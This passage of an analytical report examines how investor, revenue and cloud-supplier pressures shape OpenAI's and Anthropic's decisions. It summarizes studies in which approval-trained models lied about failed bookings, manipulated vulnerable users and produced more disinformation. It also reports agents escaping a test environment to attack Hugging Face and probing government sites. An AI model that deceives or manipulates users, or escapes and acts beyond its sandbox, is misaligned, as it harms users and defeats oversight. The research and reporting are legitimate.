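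OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have been ill anyway, but the low rate helps explain why ordinary testing can miss the problem. A tester who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of seeing no such signs.

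In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from people who had grown attached to it. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at roughly 100,000 people. OpenAI was willing to upset some of its most devoted users, but it risked losing only a small number of them.

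### Experiments on training for approval

OpenAI made several changes at once in April, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of users' approval. Some controlled experiments come closer to doing so.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from users simulated by other language models. The trained models learned to claim that a failed travel booking had gone through, and to encourage some users' harmful habits. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. More safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

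Harm to 2% of users would barely change an average across all users, such as one from an A/B test. The average might even improve, since the manipulated users also give a thumbs-up.

Batu El and James Zou studied competition for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a competitor's. The models became more persuasive and less honest, even though their instructions told them to stay truthful:

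| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are relative changes, so disinformation on social media could still be uncommon after nearly tripling. Both studies used language models as audiences, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

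*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more willing to use it again.

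This last result is the most relevant to ChatGPT, because a company that chooses between versions by how often users return would tend to choose the one that gave worse advice. The participants only said they would come back, though. In experiments on companion chatbots, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that cruder manipulation made people want to leave, so any reward for flattery may not last.

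### Code orange, code red and the arrival of advertising

In October 2025, with ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users, Turley declared a "code orange", an internal call to concentrate on an urgent problem. According to four employees, he told staff that the competitive pressure was the greatest the company had ever faced and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI continued its safety work alongside this target, improving the chatbot's handling of mental health the same month.

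Altman then declared a "code red" on 1 December. Fortune (2025) reported that he postponed OpenAI's advertising plans and other projects so that the company could focus on improving ChatGPT. He also asked for "better use of user signals" to reach the top of LM Arena. Signals of this kind had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and OpenAI said that it now balanced them with expert review and other tests. The company had a strong reason to keep using them, because they had noticeably raised the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" increase.

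Competition is the obvious explanation for both alarms. Monthly users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to PPC Land. Gemini's growth pushed OpenAI toward the same metrics that a venture investor would watch, even though Google has no venture investors to satisfy.

Schechner and colleagues write that if OpenAI had kept losing ground to competitors, it might have been unable to pay for the computing it had promised to buy. The company missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and then several monthly sales targets in 2026, and too many subscribers were cancelling, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports (1)* (2026).

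In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest subscription, so it could now earn revenue from people who would never subscribe. Brockman still defended the large free audience that September. He told the analyst Ben Thompson that about a third of Americans used ChatGPT every week, and he called its billion users an investment that would become more valuable as the models improved. But he admitted that people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine may not notice when the model gets smarter, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*.

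| Date | Weekly users | Main measure or goal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 500 million | Return rates and users' preferences |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 5% more daily users by the end of the year |
| December 2025 | Over 800 million | Better use of user signals, and first place on LM Arena |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | Time-discounted revenue |

### What time-discounted revenue rewards

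Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by the time Brockman wrote his memo of 3 December 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) put Anthropic's run-rate revenue that August at over $65bn and OpenAI's at about $40bn. OpenAI's had reached $50bn by the end of November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter.

Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He described weekly users as a proxy that would "require a second step to turn into revenue", as Constantin reports. Time-discounted revenue counts the money that OpenAI expects to receive, but gives less weight to money that arrives later. If the discount rate is r a year, revenue R that arrives after t years counts as:

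R ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose OpenAI could choose between a project that would bring in $100m after six months and one that would bring in $130m after two years. At a discount rate of 20%, the quick project is worth $91m today and the slow one $90m, so OpenAI should choose the quick project even though it earns $30m less. At 10%, they are worth $95m and $107m, so it should choose the slow one. The two are worth the same at a rate of about 19%.

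OpenAI hasn't published the rate it uses, but Brockman's other instructions suggest a high one. He told staff that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for something shorter, such as six months. He made exceptions for some long-term work, including drug development and keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier. A short horizon makes some sense because a competitor's next model could make a two-year project worthless.

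ChatGPT's figures illustrate the second step that Brockman mentioned. *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or one in twelve, pay for a subscription. If a new feature attracts 12 million more users and the same proportion subscribe at $20 a month, OpenAI gains $240m a year. If the new users are half as likely to subscribe, it gains only $120m and still has to pay for computing for all 12 million. With a business contract, OpenAI doesn't have to guess how many users will subscribe.

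Revenue is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out costs, so a product that brings in $1bn but costs $1.5bn to run would look like a success. Brockman partly addressed this by telling staff that using computing power more efficiently would free it for work that earns money. But an employee who followed only the main measure could still justify selling at a loss.

### Shorter testing before release

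Several reports suggest that OpenAI has become quicker to release its models:

- **GPT-4, March 2023:** Testers had up to six months. One person familiar with the process said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.
- **GPT-4o, May 2024:** OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests, according to a report that Windows Central cites. "We basically failed at the process," a source said.
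- **o3, April 2025:** Some testers had only days. The Financial Times based this on eight people, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes.
- **GPT-5.2, December 2025:** Executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the model during the code red. These employees wanted time to make it better, so this isn't direct evidence of weaker safety testing.

The o3 report also made more specific criticisms. OpenAI had promised to test whether extra training could make its models more useful for misuse, such as building biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. It had also run some tests on unfinished versions. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that the unfinished versions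 were nearly identical to the released ones. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes both sides.

If software now does testing that people once did by hand, the fall from six months to a few days exaggerates the change. Testers are still unlikely to find in days everything they might have found in months, particularly since some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find.

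Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. Investors' influence is harder to identify. OpenAI already had venture investors and Microsoft's money when it spent six months on GPT-4, so having these backers can't by itself explain why it later moved faster. Between 2023 and 2025, its competitors grew stronger and it needed much more money, and the reports don't separate the effects of these two changes.

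### Learning from release, and two pauses

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually is safer than developing them in secret. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that gradual release gives people and governments time to adapt, and lets the company learn while the stakes are still fairly low. The April update partly supports this argument. Within two days, the public identified a fault that weeks of internal work had failed to stop, and OpenAI concluded that real use reveals problems its own tests miss.

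But OpenAI didn't have to release the update to everyone to learn this. It said afterwards that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model first, which would probably have exposed the flattery at much less risk. Gradual release also works best for faults that people notice and complain about, and a user who believes the chatbot's praise has no reason to complain.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In July, a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI again paused training, along with evaluation, of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of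 Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

During the second pause, OpenAI went further and proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that AI developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based method described above. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

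OpenAI paused even though it was seeking $30bn from investors that September, which counts against any claim that the need for money always prevents delay. But the pauses followed serious incidents that could have frightened investors or led to lawsuits, and they affected training rather than the sale of existing products.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after news of the first pause. It was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI had added security restrictions because of the model's abilities, and Brockman called it the company's best-aligned model so far, so the release wasn't necessarily reckless. But a company can pause research for safety and still be in a hurry to release what it has already built.

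### Is free ChatGPT a form of venture predation?

ChatGPT has 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe, and OpenAI loses billions of dollars every quarter. That resembles the first two steps of Wansley and Weinstein's venture predation argument, in which investors give a startup enough money to charge less than its costs.

OpenAI's losses don't prove that it sells below cost, because they include the cost of developing future models. There is somewhat better evidence for its $200-a-month subscription, which Altman said in January 2025 was losing money because people used it more than he had expected. In September 2026, the company stopped accepting new subscribers at that price because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A shortage of computing power limited OpenAI's growth more than a shortage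 of cars usually limited Uber's.

OpenAI earns little revenue per consumer. Brockman said in November 2026 that businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). That leaves less than $25bn of the $50bn run rate for everyone else, or under $21 a year for each weekly user. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of answering their questions, so outsiders can't tell whether this revenue covers it.

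Unlike Uber's passengers, ChatGPT's free users also help OpenAI train its models when they choose between pairs of answers, and the company can now show many of them advertisements. Google Search has been free for decades on a similar basis, and few people would call free access by itself predatory.

The argument is weakest on driving out rivals. Gemini added 200 million monthly users between July and October 2025, and Anthropic earns more than OpenAI with far fewer consumers. Free ChatGPT may well prevent a small company from charging for a general chatbot, but it hasn't stopped well-funded rivals. This is closer to Uber's long price war with Lyft than to its defeat of the taxi companies.

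Even so, a listing in 2027 would let early investors start selling their shares to people who still expect a monopoly. Investors' reluctance to pay $1.25tn in late 2026 suggests that buyers have become less willing to treat a huge audience as proof of future profits. Brockman's memo responds sensibly to these doubts by giving buyers evidence of revenue instead.

### Did investors influence these decisions?

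No public document shows an investor asking OpenAI to make ChatGPT more engaging or to release a particular model sooner. Turley and Altman cited competitors in their two alarms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI is under great pressure to justify its valuation, but this is their own explanation, not one they found in a record of a decision.

The first $10bn of SoftBank's investment was due in the same month as the April 2025 update, but no reported term tied the investment to the number of users. Employees attributed HH's release to its success in tests and did not mention SoftBank.

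Brockman's memo has the clearest connection to investors. He told staff to put revenue first because becoming a public company would mean "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". The scrutiny would come from future public shareholders, who have no fund to wind up. OpenAI was adjusting its priorities to suit them before they had bought shares or could give it orders.

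### What happens to engagement when revenue comes first

Counting revenue instead of users should weaken the incentive to seek engagement in part of OpenAI's business. Its run-rate revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. A company that pays OpenAI to write software or process documents cares about the result, and its staff may be happier spending less time talking to a chatbot. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for those who can pay before making them available to everyone, according to *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026).

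For people who use ChatGPT privately, revenue may give OpenAI a different reason to want the same behaviour. OpenAI still plans to increase the number of weekly users, and it says its advertising business is growing quickly. If advertisers paid $10 a year for each of the 1.1 billion users who don't subscribe, OpenAI would earn $11bn, more than a fifth of its November run rate. Longer conversations leave room for more advertisements, and this incentive barely existed when OpenAI released the sycophantic update.

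Subscriptions create a weaker version of the same incentive, because heavy use may prevent cancellations. Cancellations are a known problem, so a product manager with a revenue target has good reason to keep subscribers attached to ChatGPT, which useful answers would do and flattery might do too.

The six-month horizon makes it harder to tell which is at work. After the April update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A flattering chatbot could raise subscriptions within weeks, while the users it harms or disappoints might take a year or more to leave. A team that has to show revenue within six months would record the gain and could move on to its next project before the losses appeared.

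## Cloud and chip companies as both investors and suppliers

Part of every dollar OpenAI earns goes to Microsoft, which owns about 27% of the company and rents it much of its computing power. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing power. These companies can invest far more than most venture funds, and they can make money from a lab in ways a venture fund can't.

### How a cloud company earns its return

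A venture fund profits from a lab only if its shares rise in value and it can eventually sell them. A large cloud company that invests in a lab can also charge the lab for computing and sell the lab's models to its own customers. Amazon does both with Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8bn from 2023 and valued its holding at roughly $74bn by April 2026. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's chips and data centres over a decade, and Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service.

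When Anthropic raises money at a higher price, Amazon can record the increase in the value of its stake as profit without selling any shares. In the first quarter of 2026, it booked $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on Anthropic this way. Unlike a venture firm, Amazon has no fund to wind up and doesn't need these paper gains to raise another one.

Suppose a venture fund and a cloud company each pay $10bn for 10% of a lab valued at $100bn. The lab spends the cloud company's $10bn on computing in that company's data centres, which costs the company $7bn to provide. The company's $3bn profit on the computing reduces the net cost of its stake to $7bn. The table shows how the two investors do, in billions of dollars, if nothing dilutes their stakes.

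| Lab's final value | Value of a 10% stake | Venture fund's gain | Cloud company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −7 |
| 70 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 210 | 21 | 11 | 14 |
| 300 | 30 | 20 | 23 |

The fund triples its money only if the lab's valuation reaches $300bn, but the cloud company's stake is worth three times its net cost at $210bn, and the company breaks even if the lab loses 30% of its value. A cloud company can therefore be satisfied with a moderately successful lab that would disappoint a venture fund.

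This advantage depends on the cloud company making a sale it wouldn't otherwise have made. If computing capacity is so scarce that another customer would have rented the same machines at the same price, the investment adds no profit on computing, and the cloud company is no better off than the fund. The 30% margin is also an assumption. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that margins were rising in Amazon's cloud business and falling in Microsoft's.

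A cloud company that invests in an AI lab still has its machines if the lab fails. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, cites an internal document in which one cloud company wrote that it would at least recover what it had spent on equipment, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. The study calls such investments "circular spending" because the lab spends much of the money on the investor's own services.

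### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13bn in OpenAI by late 2025. That year, OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of OpenAI's $34bn in total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. That is roughly $17bn, more than Microsoft had invested in six years and more than OpenAI's revenue for the year.

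The October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with a stake worth about $135bn. The two companies also agreed to new terms, which Microsoft (2025) published in summary:

- OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI.
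- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent panel of experts verified that it had reached AGI.

Before this agreement, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might announce AGI too early, because an announcement could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. OpenAI would still have had a large financial reason to seek an early verdict from the panel. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put the revenue share at 20%. That would be $21bn of the $105bn in revenue that OpenAI has told investors to expect in 2027.

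Microsoft and OpenAI removed this incentive in April 2026. OpenAI now pays the revenue share through 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves, up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, although they normally have to launch first on Azure.

Particle News puts the limit at $38bn, which is 20% of $190bn in revenue. If payments since January 2026 count towards the limit, OpenAI would have paid $28bn by the end of 2027 on its own forecasts and would probably reach the limit in 2028.

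Until then, Microsoft can gain from sales on which OpenAI loses money. Suppose OpenAI charges $100 for a service that costs $120 to provide. It loses $20 on the sale and another $20 to Microsoft's revenue share. If that $40 loss comes off OpenAI's value, Microsoft's 27% stake loses about $11, but Microsoft has collected $20 and perhaps made a profit on the computing too. No public evidence shows that Microsoft has pushed OpenAI to sell at a loss, but with these terms it has less reason than a venture fund to object to such sales.

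### Investments that arrive in stages

SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a legal restructuring. Google's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to rewarding growth. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10bn of non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20bn more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To receive the additional money, Anthropic must meet conditions in certain computing contracts and reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the payments tied to those revenue targets.

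Nolan gives the additional sum as $30bn, as does *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It's unclear whether the two figures cover the same commitments. Zinner adds that the amount available falls by up to $10bn if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing.

The targets don't seem to have put much pressure on Anthropic so far. The company said it had historically exceeded them, and by the end of June 2026 it hadn't drawn any of the money. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3bn, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

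Amazon bought about $5bn of the same kind of shares and agreed to provide up to $15bn more in $5bn installments. The later payments depend on milestones for computing capacity, not revenue. Zinner writes that Anthropic has to meet these milestones, but Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, says Amazon meets them by delivering the capacity. If Cape Fear is right, Anthropic can't get the money sooner by releasing a product.

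Amazon also holds $6.2bn of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. These have not converted into shares because conversion would take Amazon above a 12% ownership limit. Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, though either company can waive its own. When the loans fall due, Amazon can take repayment by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. These terms give both investors a large share of any gains, but they are much less demanding for Anthropic than a bank loan.

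Amazon has since become an investor in Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50bn in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity using Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Amazon now profits from growing demand for computing whichever lab wins more customers.

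Chip companies have linked their investments even more directly to equipment. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A month later, Nvidia's competitor AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. The right takes effect in stages as OpenAI installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

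Funding that depends on a lab installing chips doesn't require the lab to attract users or release a model. But it still has to pay to run the chips, so the pressure to earn revenue may come later.

### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

Broadcom, which helps Google design and make its AI chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42bn, but not in cash. An Anthropic subsidiary is leasing chips for $125.2bn over five years, and it can cover about a third of that rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later.

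The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic can use the chips to earn revenue before it has to pay for them. But a $1bn note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56bn at the lower rate and $1.90bn at the higher one.

The notes can also be converted into Anthropic shares. They may be hard to use in a crisis because, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, certain defaults would make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to cover it with notes. Google's and Amazon's shares carry no known right to demand cash in this way. The default terms resemble a redemption right, but they apply when Anthropic breaks its contract rather than when it fails to go public.

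Broadcom has taken on some of the risk. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63bn for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to support the chips' resale value, up to the value of the debt with first claim on them (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had lost much of their value, Broadcom could face a large bill.

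### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships in January 2024. Its staff published their findings a year later, based on documents the companies had provided through September 2024. The cloud companies' rights varied, but at least one partnership included each of these:

- The cloud company could advise the lab's managers and receive advance notice of important decisions.
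- The lab couldn't release a model through its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers.
- The cloud company received confidential financial data from the lab. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends.
- The two companies could place engineers in each other's teams, and the cloud company could use the lab's technology to develop its own models.

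Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024.

One cloud company had said publicly that one team decided on its investment in an AI lab and a separate team negotiated the lab's cloud spending. But FTC staff found documents from several companies that linked investment to cloud spending. One list of reasons for a partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

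None of the published rights let a cloud company order a lab to release a model. The requirement to launch on the partner's cloud could delay a release if the partner wasn't ready. The partner's access to weekly revenue figures may influence a lab's managers more, since they know an investor with more money to offer will quickly notice a slowdown. The public version of the study redacts what some of the consultation rights cover, so there may be stronger rights that outsiders can't see.

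The staff cautioned that their study wasn't a formal legal or economic analysis. Commissioners Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported only part of the agency's decision to release it (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Anthropic's spending commitments to its cloud partners have also grown since the study, which listed minimums of $4bn with Amazon and $3bn with Google. By November 2026, the minimums were $110bn with Amazon and $121.3bn with Google, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

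### Bills that don't fall with demand

Anthropic has to pay these minimums whether or not it uses the computing:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
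| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic's obligations, including leases and other purchases, total $900.9bn and run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7bn of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is more than the $65bn run-rate revenue that eWeek attributed to Anthropic in August, although the company has been growing quickly.

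Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, as of June, customers had committed to about $10.8bn in revenue that Anthropic hadn't yet earned. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its own commitments, and it has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts.

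A fixed computing bill changes which products are worth releasing. Suppose a free feature would bring in $30m a month from advertising and use $40m of computing. Releasing it loses the lab $10m a month if the lab rents computing as needed, but adds $30m a month if the lab has already paid for machines that would otherwise sit idle. A lab that has bought too much computing therefore has a strong reason to find new uses for it quickly, even uses that would lose money if it had to rent the computing.

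The reverse is true when computing is scarce. If a business customer would pay $60m for the same capacity, using it for the free feature costs the lab $30m a month. Anthropic seems closer to this situation. Ojha writes in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that its usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and that it had to limit how much customers could use Claude Code, its programming tool. For now, its fixed bills probably encourage it to serve companies that pay well rather than keep people chatting.

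Fixed bills also make a pause in development more expensive. An annual bill of $70.7bn comes to about $194m a day. If a lab with that bill stopped training for eleven days, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026, it would still owe the full amount. It could reduce the loss by using some of the machines to serve customers, but only if it kept selling its existing models. A pause would therefore cost the most when a safety problem affected those models too.

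### Patient shareholders and impatient bills

Money from cloud companies frees labs from some venture deadlines. Microsoft has been an investor in OpenAI since 2019 without needing it to go public, and Google's promised funding remains available until the end of 2030. Barrot found that a fund's age doesn't affect how corporate investors choose companies, which is consistent with this. Most of Anthropic's large corporate partners hold non-voting shares, so they can't use votes to force a sale or a change of strategy.

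But a patient shareholder can also be owed money as a supplier. A venture fund usually has to wait for an exit to get its money back, whereas Anthropic's cloud suppliers can demand payment for years, whatever Anthropic's shares are worth. Google's revenue targets and the growth needed to cover these bills both reward faster sales. Based on public evidence, the pressure on Anthropic from its computing contracts is more definite than any pressure from its venture investors' fund lives.

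The suppliers' investments may not cause this pressure. Anthropic needs computing power because customers want its products and competitors are training larger models. A lab funded entirely by venture firms, or by a charity, would have to sign similar contracts. Terms can vary widely, however. The agreements with SpaceXAI cost about $3.1bn a month at full capacity but let Anthropic leave within months. Google and Amazon may have won longer commitments because they also offered investment, though suppliers that have to build data centres would want long contracts anyway.

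The suppliers would also have trouble enforcing every payment. The Decoder reports that customers have committed to spend roughly $2tn with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of it. If either lab ran short of money, a cloud company might lower the lab's bill or invest more in it rather than lose such a large customer. The contracts would then be less rigid than they look, but the supplier could demand new rights in return.

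Anthropic has blacked out several terms that would help settle the question. According to Rijo, these include the chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity amounts tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. The revenue targets matter most. If they are fixed well below Anthropic's current sales, Google could hold back money only in a severe slump, when Anthropic would need it most. If they rise steeply each year, Anthropic has to keep growing to receive the money, even when it is doing well.

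## Anthropic, where founders and a trust hold control

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on who runs it. The venture firms that financed it can vote, but they don't have enough votes to decide the outcome. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders and a trust with no financial stake in the company could choose the whole board. Investors should therefore have almost no power to order Anthropic to pursue growth, though they may still push it toward growth in other ways.

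### Who holds the votes

The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
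| F | One share, held by a company the founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Four of the seven directors | No |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has up to five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the four directors they elect needs additional approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can therefore influence a release only through advice and their choice of directors.

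Shareholders elect the other three directors in general votes, and the founders' Class F share is enough to win any such vote by itself. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' shares make up a little under a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which wouldn't reduce their voting power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

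Venture investors had more formal power before the listing. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), certain preferred shareholders chose one director, who in April 2026 was Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Some decisions could require either that director's consent or the votes of 61% of the board. Four directors out of seven is only 57%, so the trust's directors couldn't make those decisions alone. Anthropic hasn't published the full list of these decisions, so it's hard to tell how much power this gave investors.

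The listed company reserves no board seat for investors, who gave up that power in return for shares they could eventually sell. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust's majority is less independent than it looks. In April 2026 the trust's four directors on Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Vas Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and Anthropic's president. If Amodei sided with the three directors outside this group, they would outvote the trust's other three by four to three. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to whether the trust really elects a majority.

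The trustees could replace a director who ignored their wishes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders control general votes, but the trust elects its directors through a separate right that those votes don't cover. To override that right, the founders need support from the Class E shares, which give employees a say on a few protected matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Employees would therefore probably decide a serious dispute between founders and trustees.

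OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023, but their threat to leave helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in a similar conflict. Many of them presumably own stock or options, so they would lose money if a cautious board lowered the share price. A *Harvard Law Review* note that Fried and Reiter cite calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a company's mission.

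But the employees' vote also protects the trust, because the founders can't overrule the trust without it. Staff who believed managers were moving too fast could refuse to vote with the founders.

### What investors gained, and whether they were in a hurry

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75tn, according to the Associated Press. Dividing that figure by the valuation in an earlier round gives an investor's gain before dilution:

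| Round | Valuation | Time until listing | Gain before dilution | Gain after later share sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183bn | 14 months | 9.6 times | About 7.6 times |
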